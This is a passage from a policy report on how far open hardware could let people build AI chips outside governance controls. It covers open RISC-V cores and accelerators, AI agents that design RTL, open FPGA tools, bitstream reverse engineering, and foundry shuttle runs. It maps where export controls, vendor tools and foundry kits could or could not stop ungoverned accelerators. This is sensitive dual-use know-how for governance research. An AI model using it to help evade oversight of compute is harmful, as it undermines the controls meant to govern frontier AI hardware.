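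A mining chip needs almost no memory because its pipeline holds everything a hash requires, so the designer can fill the chip with copies of one circuit. By contrast, on Google's first TPU, a 28 nm AI accelerator, a 24-megabyte memory takes up a third of the area and the matrix-multiplication unit only a quarter, and the TPU still needs two banks of separate memory chips.

Miners also exchange little data. Each machine receives a header and reports back only when it finds a good nonce, so thousands of them can run over ordinary internet connections. Accelerators training a model together have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Their designer must add fast links and usually a fast memory interface, and both are among the most expensive circuits to license.

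Faults also matter less in mining. A broken pipeline loses only its own attempts, and anyone can check a winning nonce with a single calculation. mrb points out that mining in effect tests the chip, because a chip that finds solutions at the expected rate is working. An AI chip is harder to verify. Neural networks can tolerate some imprecision, but a serious arithmetic error during training can alter the weights and affect every later step.

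Bitcoin mining has always used SHA-256, while AI methods keep changing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that FPGA designs for two image-recognition networks improved up to sixfold beyond what better hardware could explain. An FPGA owner can load an improved design onto the same chip, but the owner of a custom chip may have to pay for a new one. A programmable AI chip can avoid some of these replacements, but it needs more complex hardware and software.

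Khazraee and colleagues modeled chips for Bitcoin mining and deep learning. Even at 250 nm, their Bitcoin chip was about 12 times cheaper to buy and run than a GPU for the same hashing. Their deep-learning chip needed 40 nm or newer, because they required it to run at about 600 MHz to return answers on time. That limit isn't strict, since a user willing to wait longer could accept a slower chip. The deep-learning chip also cost more to develop, at $3.3 million on 40 nm compared with $1.8 million for the Bitcoin chip.

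The biggest weakness in the analogy is that miners were replacing GPUs with no dedicated circuits for SHA-256, whereas current AI GPUs already have dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. In the model, a server full of 28 nm deep-learning chips used 7.4 watts per trillion operations per second, over 100 times less than the Nvidia K20X, a GPU from 2012. But Nvidia's A100 needs only about 1 watt for the same throughput at its peak 16-bit rate. The server's figure includes more than the chips, so the comparison is rough, but most of the advantage that the model found has gone.

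### Lessons for the three tasks

The miners' example applies best to ordinary private computing. A small group could test an open processor on an FPGA, raise a few hundred thousand dollars and have it made at a mature node. But a processor has many more functions to check than a hashing pipeline, and it needs memory. Licenses for a memory controller and its interface cost $275,000 at 130 nm, according to prices Khazraee and colleagues collected in 2016, though at 180 nm a free controller for older, slower memory would be enough. The group would also have to find buyers who value a trustworthy machine, since it could not promise that the machine would earn back its price.

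Moving from FPGAs to custom chips would probably not improve performance as much for running an existing model as it did for Bitcoin mining. A custom chip with the same memory as an FPGA would face the same bandwidth limit when generating text for one user. The owner would still have to buy that memory, so the cost per token could not fall nearly as far as the cost per hash did. Custom arithmetic circuits would help more when serving many users at once, but GPUs also perform best under those conditions.

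The speed of mining's growth is the part of this history most relevant to training a frontier model. By July 2017 the network was making 6 billion billion attempts per second. Even if every machine had been an Antminer S9, this would have required about 440,000 of them, drawing nearly 600 megawatts. The industry reached this size four and a half years after the first custom miner, using chips from the leading foundries and machines that never had to work together. A state that tried to train a model on chips from its own older fabs would have neither advantage.

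## Open processor and accelerator designs

A general-purpose processor or an AI accelerator is much more complex than a Bitcoin-mining chip, but universities and companies have published complete designs that anyone may load onto an FPGA or adapt for a foundry. The open processors are already good enough for ordinary private computing. The open AI accelerators are less useful, mainly because hardly anyone publishes the circuits needed to supply them with data.

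### RISC-V and open cores

An instruction set defines the commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and the pattern of bits that represents each. A program compiled for one instruction set won't run directly on a processor built for another. Most laptops and desktops use x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD, and nearly all phones use Arm's instruction set. RISC-V (pronounced "risk five"), which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2010, is free for anyone to implement or modify, as CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* explains. RISC-V International, a nonprofit association in Switzerland, manages the specification.

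The specification defines what each instruction must do, but not the circuit that does it. That circuit is called a core, and its designer writes it as RTL. Many RISC-V cores are secret commercial products. A core is open only if its designer has published the RTL under a license that lets other people build it. RISC-V International also distinguished the specification from cores when US lawmakers questioned its work, replying that it provides no chip designs or open cores, according to ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024).

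### Processor cores in simulation and in silicon

Designers often compare cores using CoreMark, a small benchmark program for simple processors, and SPEC CPU, a suite of larger programs that includes a compiler and a chess engine. Dividing a score by the clock speed shows how much work the core does per clock cycle. Some scores are measured on finished chips, while others come from simulating the RTL, which requires the designer to assume a clock speed and a memory system.

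| Core | License | Performance | Source of the figure | Made in silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VexRiscv | MIT | 2.57 CoreMark points per MHz | Project documentation | Yes, in 130 nm test chips |
| CVA6 | Solderpad | 1.7 GHz at 22 nm | Chip | Yes |
| XuanTie C910 | Apache 2.0 | 2.2 times CVA6's instructions per cycle | Simulation | Yes, in volume |
| BOOM | BSD | About 1.2 instructions per cycle on SPEC CPU2017 | Simulation on an FPGA | Yes, earlier versions |
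| XiangShan Nanhu V2 | Mulan PSL v2 | About 10 SPEC CPU2006 points per GHz | Chip | Yes |
| XiangShan Kunminghu | Mulan PSL v2 | 14.7 SPEC CPU2006 points per GHz | Simulation | Not by August 2024 |

All of these licenses allow commercial use and modification. A few open cores have stricter terms. *RISC-V and machine learning* (2026), a survey, lists one under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their changes.

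VexRiscv is a 32-bit core small enough to fit on even a cheap FPGA. It takes up 1,935 lookup tables, according to project figures cited in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026).

CVA6 is a 64-bit core that can run Linux. It issues instructions in the order the program lists them. Alibaba's XuanTie C910 can start a later instruction first if its inputs are ready, a technique called out-of-order execution. Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues (2025), in *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores*, implemented both in the same 22 nm process. The C910 completed 2.2 times as many instructions per cycle and needed 75% more area. Their simulation assumed that main memory had no delay, so the 2.2 ratio could be different in a real computer.

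*X-OPM* (2026) reports a layout of Alibaba's smaller C906 core on a mature 28 nm node. The layout covers 0.87 square millimeters and meets its timing at 1 GHz. These figures come from commercial design software, but the core is already in mass production.

BOOM, the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine, is the product of more than a decade of university research. Its developers reported in 2018 that a 28 nm test chip ran at 1 GHz. The figure in the table is for a newer version that Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues used as the starting point for *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026). They estimate that this version, with its cache, would take up 4.75 square millimeters at 16 nm and run at 1.02 GHz.

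XiangShan, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the fastest of these designs. *XiangShan* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Nanhu V2 chip ran at 2.5 GHz and scored about 10 points per GHz, or roughly 25 in total. The newer Kunminghu design scored 44 in simulation at an assumed 3 GHz, and almost 50 with a better compiler. The academy's *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026) gave XiangShan a "measured" 16.5 points per GHz without naming a chip. That is almost the same as the simulated result with the better compiler (16.7 points per GHz), so it isn't clear that anyone has measured it on a physical chip.

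A 1 GHz core that runs Linux is slow by current standards but sufficient for writing documents and sending messages. Several open designs already provide this, and at least one, BOOM, has worked as a 28 nm chip.

### AI accelerators

Open-source AI accelerators usually perform matrix multiplication with a grid of multiply-accumulate units. In a common arrangement called a systolic array, each unit holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right while running totals move down, so each input passes through many units after a single fetch from memory.

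Nvidia published the design of its NVDLA accelerator in 2017 under its own open license, and its Xavier chip contains a version of it. Gemmini, from Berkeley, is a program that generates the RTL for an accelerator of whatever size the user chooses. It has a BSD license, and its developers have had test chips made. Vortex, from Georgia Tech, is a programmable GPU based on an extended version of RISC-V, with an Apache license. Its developers ran 32 cores on an Altera Stratix 10 FPGA in 2021, with a peak rate of only 25.6 billion operations per second.

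Voyager is a newer generator from Stanford. *Voyager* (Prabhu, Xie et al., 2025) compares it with published figures for NVDLA and Gemmini, all with 256 multiply-accumulate units, 8-bit numbers and a 1 GHz clock. Voyager took 17 milliseconds to process one picture with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, compared with 22 for NVDLA and 44 for Gemmini, though Gemmini's grid was 28% smaller. The Voyager results come from synthesis and simulation, and the paper reports neither a chip nor a license.

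Their largest configuration has 4,096 units and takes up 3.9 square millimeters at 16 nm. At 1 GHz it could perform 8.2 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 66. Twenty-five copies on one chip would exceed 1,600, the lower of the two TPP thresholds in entry 3A090.a. They would need about 120 square millimeters, including the 25% that Prabhu and colleagues add for layout. Even if the rest of the chip doubled that area, its performance density would be about 6.7, above the required 5.92. On paper, anyone with access to a 16 nm process could use a published design to reach the range that export law treats as advanced.

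Keeping those units busy would be much harder. Prabhu and colleagues found that a grid of 1,024 units used 99.8% of its capacity for useful work while processing a 512-token prompt with a small Llama model, which took about 0.7 seconds. But they give no results for generating text, which depends far more on memory speed.

### What the repositories leave out

The most expensive part missing from an open design is usually a fast memory interface. A memory controller combines ordinary logic, which designers can publish as RTL, with analog circuits that send and receive signals at high speed. Licenses for both cost $275,000 even at 130 nm, according to Khazraee and colleagues' 2016 figures. A builder using one bank of ordinary memory, at 17 gigabytes per second, could generate at most about 4 tokens per second with a 4-gigabyte model. An FPGA board with high-bandwidth memory has a limit of 115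 tokens per second, and its owner pays no separate license fee for the interface.

Fast links between chips present a similar problem. Without them, a builder can't efficiently split a large model across several chips, let alone train one. FPGAs often include suitable transceivers as hard blocks, but someone ordering a custom chip has to license them or accept slow connections, which would restrict the chip to models that fit in its own memory.

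Other analog blocks include clock generators and the circuits around the edge of the chip that connect it to the board. Engineers design these transistor by transistor for one manufacturing process, so the blocks are harder to move to another foundry than RTL is. On-chip memory is also specific to the process. When Cui and colleagues evaluated BOOM on an open 130 nm process, they estimated the size and speed of its memories with a mathematical model. A builder would have to get real memory blocks from the foundry or a specialist, or design them and probably pay for a trial run.

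Software is the most important gap for someone who already has a working accelerator. NVDLA's compiler accepts models written for Caffe, a framework that most researchers abandoned years ago. Gemmini's software uses ONNX, a more current exchange format, but Prabhu and colleagues say that earlier generators still require manual work to convert models. Voyager accepts models from PyTorch, the standard framework today. With the others, engineers have to work on support for every new type of model, and the builder may end up with fast hardware that runs only old networks.

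Processor cores have better software, but they can be hard to connect to other components. Fu and colleagues had to replace the C910's interrupt controllers, rework its debugging hardware and convert its non-standard memory interface before it could boot Linux on an FPGA with their other open components. BOOM and XiangShan are written in Chisel, a hardware language with limited support in commercial tools, although XiangShan's developers also supply a version in Verilog, which is more common.

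### Designs written by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the work of writing and adapting RTL. The startup Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification for a small RISC-V core, a reference simulator and open-source layout tools. In March, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that the agent had produced several finished layouts after 12 hours. The agent wrote the RTL, ran test programs on it in simulation and compared every result with the reference simulator's. In one early version, an instruction that should have been skipped after a jump still ran and wrote a wrong value. The agent traced the error through the recorded signals and identified the faulty logic.

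The best version of the core reached 1.48 GHz and a simulated CoreMark score of 3,261, or 2.2 points per MHz. VexRiscv, which anyone can download, scores slightly higher per MHz. Krishna and colleagues call their core Linux-capable but do not report booting Linux on it, and it lacks the atomic instructions that the standard RISC-V version of Linux requires. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process that no foundry runs. Anyone building the chip would have to redo the layout for a real process and add caches.

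Verkor's next system, described in May in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), took on a harder task. The agent started from a research paper on TurboQuant, a method for compressing the key-value cache, and spent 80 hours designing an accelerator called VerTQ. VerTQ stores the cache in compressed form and performs the attention calculation, which a language model uses to relate the current token to earlier text. Another processor still has to run the rest of the model.

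VerTQ shrinks the cache by a factor of 4.3. For Llama 3 8B with 128,000 tokens of context, the cache would shrink from 17.2 gigabytes to 4, and the model and cache together would fit in 16 gigabytes of memory. On an FPGA board with 460 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the maximum speed would rise from 22 to about 58 tokens per second if the accelerator could keep up with the memory.

Software placed and routed the design for a large AMD FPGA at 125 MHz, but Krishna and colleagues tested it only in simulation, not on a board, using data from a 4-billion-weight model and only 64 tokens of context. The same agent extended an open Ethernet switch design with a circuit that sums numbers from several accelerators, which distributed training does constantly. This shows that agents can design the digital half of a chip-to-chip link, though the FPGA's fixed transceivers would still have to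 provide the analog half.

MiracleGro, which Cui and colleagues described in November, improves an existing core, BOOM. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, study records of how BOOM runs benchmark programs, propose changes and write the RTL. Automated tests then check each new version in an environment the agents can't alter. In less than a month, the agents increased BOOM's instructions per cycle by 85% and its estimated clock speed at 130 nm by 27%. Together these gains made it 2.34 times as fast on SPEC CPU2017, but the new version needed 33% more area.

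Cui and colleagues ran all 30 trillion instructions of the benchmark on an FPGA, which they used as a fast simulator to count clock cycles. They took the clock speed from synthesis software and made no chip. When they synthesized the improved core for a commercial 16 nm process, its slowest path was 14% longer than the original's. If the gain in instructions per cycle held, the speedup there would be about 1.6 times instead of 2.34 times. The agents had received timing feedback only from the 130 nm process, whose design kit is public. Confidentiality agreements kept them from seeing the 16 nm kit.

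Itoh and Kadomoto provide the clearest hardware measurement. Under human supervision, their agents turned a very simple core into an out-of-order one. On an FPGA board at 130 MHz, it scored 5.61 CoreMark points per MHz, 12% more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, a strong open core for FPGAs. Testing on the board also exposed a fault in one experimental version, which was faster in a 10-iteration test but slowed down at iteration 238 and never recovered.

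| Project | Simulated | FPGA | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor, March 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Design Conductor 2.0, May 2026 | Yes | Layout for an FPGA, not run on a board | No |
| Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, at 130 MHz | No |
| MiracleGro, November 2026 | Yes | As a simulator | No |

A 2024 project called ChatCPU, cited by Itoh and Kadomoto, nonetheless reported sending an AI-assisted RISC-V processor design to a foundry. For a small group, these agents mainly make customization cheaper. The group could ask for a core that suits its FPGA, or an accelerator for a new type of model, without hiring a design team, but it would still have to confirm that the result works. Krishna and colleagues write that verification often accounts for more than half the cost of a chip, and they still want experienced engineers to guide the agent.

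### Proposals to restrict RISC-V

US lawmakers first called for limits on RISC-V work in 2023 because they feared it would help China escape its dependence on Western chip designs. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, wanted every American person or company to get an export license before working with Chinese entities on the technology, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. That November, Gallagher and 16 other lawmakers made this demand in a letter to the Commerce Department, quoted in WTTL's *China Hawks Call for Controls on Open Source Chip Design*.

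The export rules leave little room for controlling the designs themselves because they generally do not apply to technology published without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. In a 2025 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Office of Senator Warner acknowledged that the bureau has treated most open-source technology as outside its rules, but warned that American firms may be giving China lasting advantages. Private technical help is easier to restrict because it isn't public. However, RISC-V International's *RISC-V Impact on Technology and Innovation* notes that a September 2022 rule made it easier to share certain technology while developing standards.

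In 2020 Commerce narrowed the exemption for published files, which no longer covers files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a finished layout. But a ban on publishing layouts would change little, because layouts for commercial processes contain the foundry's confidential components and designers rarely publish them. Published designs are usually RTL, which needs much more work before anyone can manufacture a chip from it.

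RISC-V International's location is another obstacle. The association moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, partly to protect itself from geopolitics. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the bureau therefore can't stop the association from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies. CSET thought controls on Americans' standards work were probably the only regulatory tool with a chance of slowing China down.

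Opponents also argue that restrictions would do more harm than good. ITIF, a technology policy institute, maintains that the standard contains nothing sensitive, since companies have no reason to give away valuable secrets. According to TechCentral, RISC-V International's chief executive predicted that restrictions would slow the development of better chips everywhere. In an open letter to President Biden, *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, the hardware designer Andrew Huang objected on free-expression grounds and argued that RISC-V gives American companies a way to compete with Arm.

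These proposals would do little to stop people from building ungoverned chips, whatever their merits as policy toward China. A licensing rule for work with Chinese entities would not affect an American or European who downloads a core. Two of the strongest open cores, XiangShan and the C910, come from China, and copies of all of them are already in circulation. NVDLA does not depend on RISC-V. The Design Conductor results further weaken the case for restricting designs, since an agent can write a simple core from a short description and the public instruction manual. AI companies could refuse to let their models design accelerators, but Itoh and Kadomoto used one of Alibaba's Qwen models for the implementation work and American models to coordinate it.

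Restrictions on open hardware could also hurt the people who build on-chip controls. OpenTitan, a project led by Google and the nonprofit lowRISC, is an open design for a security chip that checks a device's firmware at startup and guards its secret keys. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is a block built into larger data-center chips to do the same job. Its processor is an open RISC-V core that Western Digital originally developed. A location check or an operating license needs both functions. The same restrictions could affect flexHEG, whose design is also open source.

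## Open design tools and documented bitstream formats

Before anyone can use a published design, software must turn it into a bitstream for an FPGA or a layout for a custom chip. Most designers get that software from the company that made their FPGA or, for custom chips, from one of three large suppliers: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A government could order these companies to make their tools reject certain designs, such as AI accelerators without an on-chip control, but the order would affect only people who need those tools.

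Free, open-source tools can already handle the whole design process for many small or older FPGAs and for custom chips at 130 or 180 nm. They can't yet do so for FPGAs with high-bandwidth memory, the ones that generate text at a useful speed. For custom chips on newer processes, the main obstacle is that foundries keep their design kits confidential.

### From RTL to a bitstream

The main open tools for FPGAs are Yosys and nextpnr. Yosys performs synthesis, which translates the RTL into the lookup tables, flip-flops and hard blocks of a particular chip family. nextpnr then positions these elements (placement) and connects them (routing). It puts connected elements close together where it can, because long connections slow the circuit, and it finds another path when two signals need the same wire. A small program then generates the bitstream, which contains the bits that set every table and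 switch.

That last step is the hardest to do without the FPGA's maker. Makers typically don't disclose which bit controls which part of the chip, according to *SoK*, a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026). For example, nextpnr can place and route a design for the NG-Ultra, a French FPGA for spacecraft, but the bitstream format is proprietary, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2024). So nextpnr passes its result to the maker's own program, Impulse, which writes the file. The maker could still refuse a design at that point.

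### How volunteers documented the formats

Volunteers have worked out many bitstream formats by experimenting with the makers' software. They build a small design, change one thing, such as the contents of a lookup table, and build it again. The bits that differ between the two bitstreams control what they changed. According to *Silinx* (2026), three projects compared many small designs this way: IceStorm for Lattice's iCE40 chips, Trellis for Lattice's ECP5 and X-Ray for the 7-series from Xilinx, which AMD now owns. Project Apicula, which covers chips from the Chinese maker Gowin, also extracts information from Gowin's data files.

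A large FPGA has millions of switches, too many to test one at a time. But FPGAs repeat the same few types of tile across the chip, so a result for one tile holds for all others of its type. One build can also test many switches at once. In *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6*, Maló (2026) gave each switch its own pattern of on and off across a series of builds. A bit in the bitstream that followed the same pattern had to belong to that switch. Twenty builds were enough to identify the bits for all 4,072 switches in one design.

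Maló needed about 7,000 runs of Xilinx's old software to document the Spartan-3E, at roughly a minute each, or about five days of computer time. To check the result, Maló had Xilinx's software and the open tools each write a bitstream for the same placed and routed design, and the files matched byte for byte. The open router avoids any switch whose bits nobody has measured, so a gap in the documentation causes an error message instead of a faulty circuit.

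A matching file doesn't prove that the open tools place and route well, so Maló also compared them with Xilinx's software on 67 open-source designs. Xilinx's software could not read 15 of these, including several RISC-V cores, and failed on seven more at a later step. On the 45 designs that both could build, the open tools' circuits used 15% to 21% less of the chip. Their slowest path was 8% to 14% shorter at two of the three settings and 12% longer at the third. On this chip, a user loses very little by switching to the open tools.

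The legality of bitstream analysis is less certain. Karadağ and colleagues report that FPGA makers try to prohibit it in their license terms. Maló relies on a European Union directive that lets lawful users of a program observe how it works.

### Which FPGAs the open tools cover

The table draws on Maló's results and the status lists of nextpnr and Project Combine, which is building a database of FPGA internals. A flow is complete if a user can go from RTL to bitstream without the maker's software. Sizes are the rounded number of lookup tables or similar elements in each family's largest chip.

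| Family | Node | Size | Open-tool support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 | 40 nm | 8,000 | Complete flow |
| Lattice ECP5 | 40 nm | 85,000 | Complete flow |
| Gowin GW1N and GW2A | 55 nm | 55,000 | Complete flow for selected chips |
| Cologne Chip GateMate | 28 nm | 41,000 | Complete flow |
| Xilinx Spartan-3E | 90 nm | 30,000 | Complete flow for four chips |
| Xilinx Spartan-6 | 45 nm | 92,000 | Complete flow for two chips, some clock settings missing |
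| Xilinx 7-series | 28 nm | 1.2 million | Complete flow for some chips, mostly smaller ones |
| Altera Cyclone V | 28 nm | 300,000 | Experimental |
| NanoXplore NG-Ultra | 28 nm | Over 500,000 | Placement and routing only |
| AMD UltraScale+ | 16 nm | 4 million | Experimental placement and routing only |
| AMD Versal | 7 nm | Over 8 million | No usable flow |

On its *Toolchain & Downloads* page, Cologne Chip, a small German FPGA maker, offers the open tools Yosys and nextpnr as the full toolchain for its chips.

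The 7-series is the most powerful family with a complete open flow. Mender's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* demonstrates the flow on a chip that combines 7-series logic with an Arm processor, without using Vivado, AMD's current design software. But sources disagree about how much of the series volunteers have documented. Project Combine marks its 7-series bitstream data as complete, though nobody has started verifying it, while Karadağ and colleagues describe Project X-Ray as usable but incomplete. Volunteers have worked mainly on the smaller chips. Project X-Ray has concentrated on one size of Artix-7, and in *Kintex nextpnr* the funder NLnet describes a grant to extend the open tools to the larger Kintex-7.

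No current high-end FPGA family has a complete open design flow. For UltraScale+, the experimental nextpnr-xilinx still needs Vivado to produce the bitstream. Project U-Ray was started to document the format, but its public code has not changed for about five years. Karadağ and colleagues found that published research on UltraScale+ covers the lookup tables and memories but not the routing, which is needed to connect a circuit. They attribute the slow progress partly to Vivado, because it doesn't let users set individual elements in isolation, while Xilinx's older software often did. Researchers can still look for statistical links between designs and bits, but that takes more work. nextpnr's list of supported chips includes none of Altera's high-end ones.

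These gaps hardly affect ordinary private computing. The open VexRiscv core needs fewer than 2,000 lookup tables, so it would fit on almost any chip in the table. The gaps matter more for running AI models, because the FPGA boards that do it well, AMD's U280, U55C and V80, all use UltraScale+ or Versal chips. A 7-series board with one 64-bit bank of DDR3, an older memory standard, might read 12.8 gigabytes per second. At that rate, it could run a 4-gigabyte model at about 3 tokens per second at most, compared with 115 on a U280.

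AMD's tools therefore matter for AI work, but AMD would find it hard to block designs through them. A new version that rejected certain designs would not change the copies customers already have. People still use Xilinx's last tool for the Spartan-3E, which has not changed since 2013. AMD would have more influence over future chips because they need new software, especially if AMD made those chips accept only approved, encrypted bitstreams.

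### AI help with documentation

AI has started to reduce the labor of documenting FPGAs. Maló, the Spartan project's sole author, had Anthropic's Claude Code write the software under supervision. In October 2026 the project was using its own placement and routing programs, and within a month it had replaced them with versions of nextpnr adapted to both Spartan families.

In April 2026 a developer who posts as 14sea described using Claude Code to map the bits of an Altera Cyclone chip. 14sea believed that one person directing an AI model could now do in days most of what used to take a community months. But the map was far from finished. It covered one group of short connections well and about 35% of another, and 14sea was asking for help with the long-distance wires.

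Both projects dealt with older chips, which are easier to experiment on. An AI agent can write test designs and analyze the results, but it can't control individual switches through Vivado. Even so, it would be risky to base a policy on the secrecy of the UltraScale+ format. One successful project would end that secrecy, because anyone could then copy the results.

### OpenROAD and open process design kits

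For custom chips, the open flow also begins with Yosys, which this time translates the RTL into standard cells. OpenROAD then does the physical design, following the stages described in *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The program draws the chip's outline, positions large blocks such as memories and lays a grid of power wires. After placing the cells, it adds a clock tree, a network of buffers that delivers each clock tick to all the flip-flops at nearly the same time. Then it routes the remaining signals through the metal layers. Designers often use another open program, KLayout, to write the GDSII file.

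All of this depends on a process design kit (PDK). Three well-known open kits describe real production processes: SkyWater's at 130 nm, GlobalFoundries' at 180 nm and one at 130 nm from IHP, a German research institute. Anyone can download them without signing an agreement. All three processes are several generations behind 28 nm, so a chip made with them will be much slower and less efficient than even an older commercial accelerator.

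Open kits for newer nodes also exist, but they are often predictive, meaning that they are based on researchers' estimates of what such a process would be like. Arizona State University and Arm developed one of them, ASAP7, the 7 nm kit that Verkor's agent used for its processor. A real foundry's kit contains transistor models fitted to measurements of its own wafers and spacing rules that match what its equipment can print. ASAP7's values match no production line, so a layout that passes all its checks would still break a real foundry's rules.

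For 28 nm and newer processes, foundries generally release process design kits only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The foundry therefore knows who the customer is before layout work begins, and it can refuse to supply the kit or withdraw permission to use it. Open tools don't remove this control, because although OpenROAD can work with a confidential kit, the designer still has to get the kit from the foundry.

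AI agents can replace some of the engineers' work, but they don't remove the need for commercial layout software and the foundry's kit. Li and colleagues built a team of agents that turns a netlist, the network of cells that synthesis produces, into a finished layout without human help. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the agents passed 84.4% of the benchmark, against 18.9% for the model alone. The test designs included a version of NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator, with nearly 1.5 million cells. But the agents were operating Cadence's commercial layout program, and the benchmark uses commercial processes such as TSMC's 28 nm. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents with commercial tools. The version planned for release uses open tools and kits such as NanGate45, but no foundry can manufacture designs made with NanGate45.

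### The Transformer Accelerator

*Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) is an example of what one independent researcher can do with open tools. It describes a design for running language models with 8-bit numbers. The design has 64 multiply-accumulate units and reads the model's weights from external memory. In simulation, it ran all of t5-small, a translation model with 60 million weights, and translated ten English proverbs into French, German or Romanian. Every result matched a software copy of the design, and five of the translations were identical to those of the original, higher-precision model.

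Shashank then used Yosys, OpenROAD and KLayout to produce a layout for SkyWater's 130 nm process. The die measures 5.48 by 5.48 millimeters, or about 30 square millimeters, of which the logic needs only 2.73. Much of the rest is empty because Shashank spread the cells out so that the routing software would not run out of memory. The kit also had no ready-made memory blocks of the right dimensions, so the tools built the accelerator's memories from flip-flops, which take up far more space.

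The finished layout could run at only 5.76 MHz, against a target of 100 MHz. At that speed it performs 0.74 billion operations per second, compared with 92 trillion for Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip. Shashank reports that the accelerator is about 20 times as fast as a 22-thread laptop processor, but this assumes a 1 GHz clock. At 5.76 MHz, its best overall rate would fall from 115 tokens per second to about 0.7, compared with 5.1 for the laptop processor running unoptimized software.

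The low speed comes mostly from the design. Its circuits for rescaling results do all their work in one long step, which a more experienced team would divide into several shorter ones. ASICMiner's Bitcoin chip ran at about 330 MHz on a 130 nm process. At that speed, the accelerator would generate about 38 tokens per second with this very small model.

The layout passes the routing checks, but these don't quite confirm that the chip is manufacturable, as Shashank claims they do. Shashank switched off the step that protects transistors from electric charge building up on long wires during manufacture, because the repairs left too little room for the wiring, and describes the layout as unfit for production. Still, one person got from RTL to a nearly complete layout without a commercial design tool or a confidentiality agreement. The first outsider who could object would be whoever sold Shashank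 a place on a production run.

### The 2025 restriction on design software

The United States briefly tested its leverage over commercial design tools in 2025. A rule from August 2022 had covered only software for gate-all-around transistors, which succeed fin transistors at the most advanced nodes. In late May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security greatly broadened the controls, sending letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that required a license for sales of chip design software to China. It withdrew the requirement on July 2 as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

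The episode showed that Washington can act quickly, because three companies supply most of the software and the bureau can bind them by letter without writing a new public rule. It also showed that China had leverage and that the US government was willing to trade the restriction away. The restriction lasted six weeks, a short time compared with how long it takes to design a chip, so it revealed little about how well Chinese designers could manage without the software. A longer ban would have done more damage but also given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Empyrean.

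The letters restricted who could buy the tools, regardless of what the buyer meant to design. A rule against ungoverned accelerators would be harder to apply, because the software would have to recognize a forbidden design on a customer's own computer. A designer willing to use 130 nm could switch to OpenROAD. At 28 nm and below, the foundry could enforce such a rule more easily, since the customer needs the foundry's design kit to begin the layout and its fab to make the chip.

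## Getting a small batch of chips made

Someone who wants a custom chip has to persuade a foundry to make it. On an old process, a customer who shares the production run with others can get fifty chips for a few thousand euros. Thousands of chips on a newer process, or even a few large accelerators, cost millions. Either way, the customer must give the foundry the complete layout.

### Masks and shared runs

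Every chip design needs its own set of masks, as SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* explains. The set costs the same whether the fab uses it for one wafer or a thousand, so it accounts for most of the price of a small batch. Khazraee and colleagues collected these prices in 2017:

| Node | Mask set | One wafer | Wafer diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $105,000 | $790 | 200 mm |
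| 130 nm | $290,000 | $2,950 | 300 mm |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $3,300 | 300 mm |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $7,600 | 300 mm |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $11,100 | 300 mm |

The figures for 130 and 65 nm still look about right. An engineering run buys a full mask set and a few wafers. *TSMC 130 nm status* (July 2026), by OMEGA, a French laboratory that designs chips for physics experiments, puts the price of a run at $300,000 for TSMC's 130 nm process and $750,000 for 65 nm. But for 90 nm masks, SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) estimates $165,000, much less than the $560,000 given by Khazraee and colleagues.

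A shuttle spreads the cost of the masks over many customers. The fab's lithography machine projects the mask pattern onto one small rectangle of the wafer at a time until it has covered the wafer. A customer with a dedicated mask set fills that rectangle with copies of one chip. On a shuttle, the rectangle holds many different designs, and each customer pays for the area its design takes up. But each projection then yields only one copy of each design, so a wafer that could hold more than a thousand copies of a chip might yield fewer than a hundred.

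MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California, pioneered this arrangement and has handled more than 60,000 designs, according to USC Viterbi's *The MOSIS Service of ISI and SkyWater Collaborate on Silicon IC Design* (2022). Similar brokers include Europractice, CMP in France and CMC Microsystems in Canada. The chip-services company GS Microelectronics acquired Muse Semiconductor, a broker for TSMC's processes, in October 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *GS Microelectronics Acquires Muse Semiconductor to Expand Global MPW Services* (2025).

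### What the broker and foundry learn from an order

An order for TSMC's May 2026 shuttle at 28 nm took six months, according to the dates in Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026). The customer had to reserve a place by January 26. When a customer reserves a place, the broker learns who the customer is, which process it wants and roughly how large the chip will be. For several foundries, Europractice also collects information for export-control checks.

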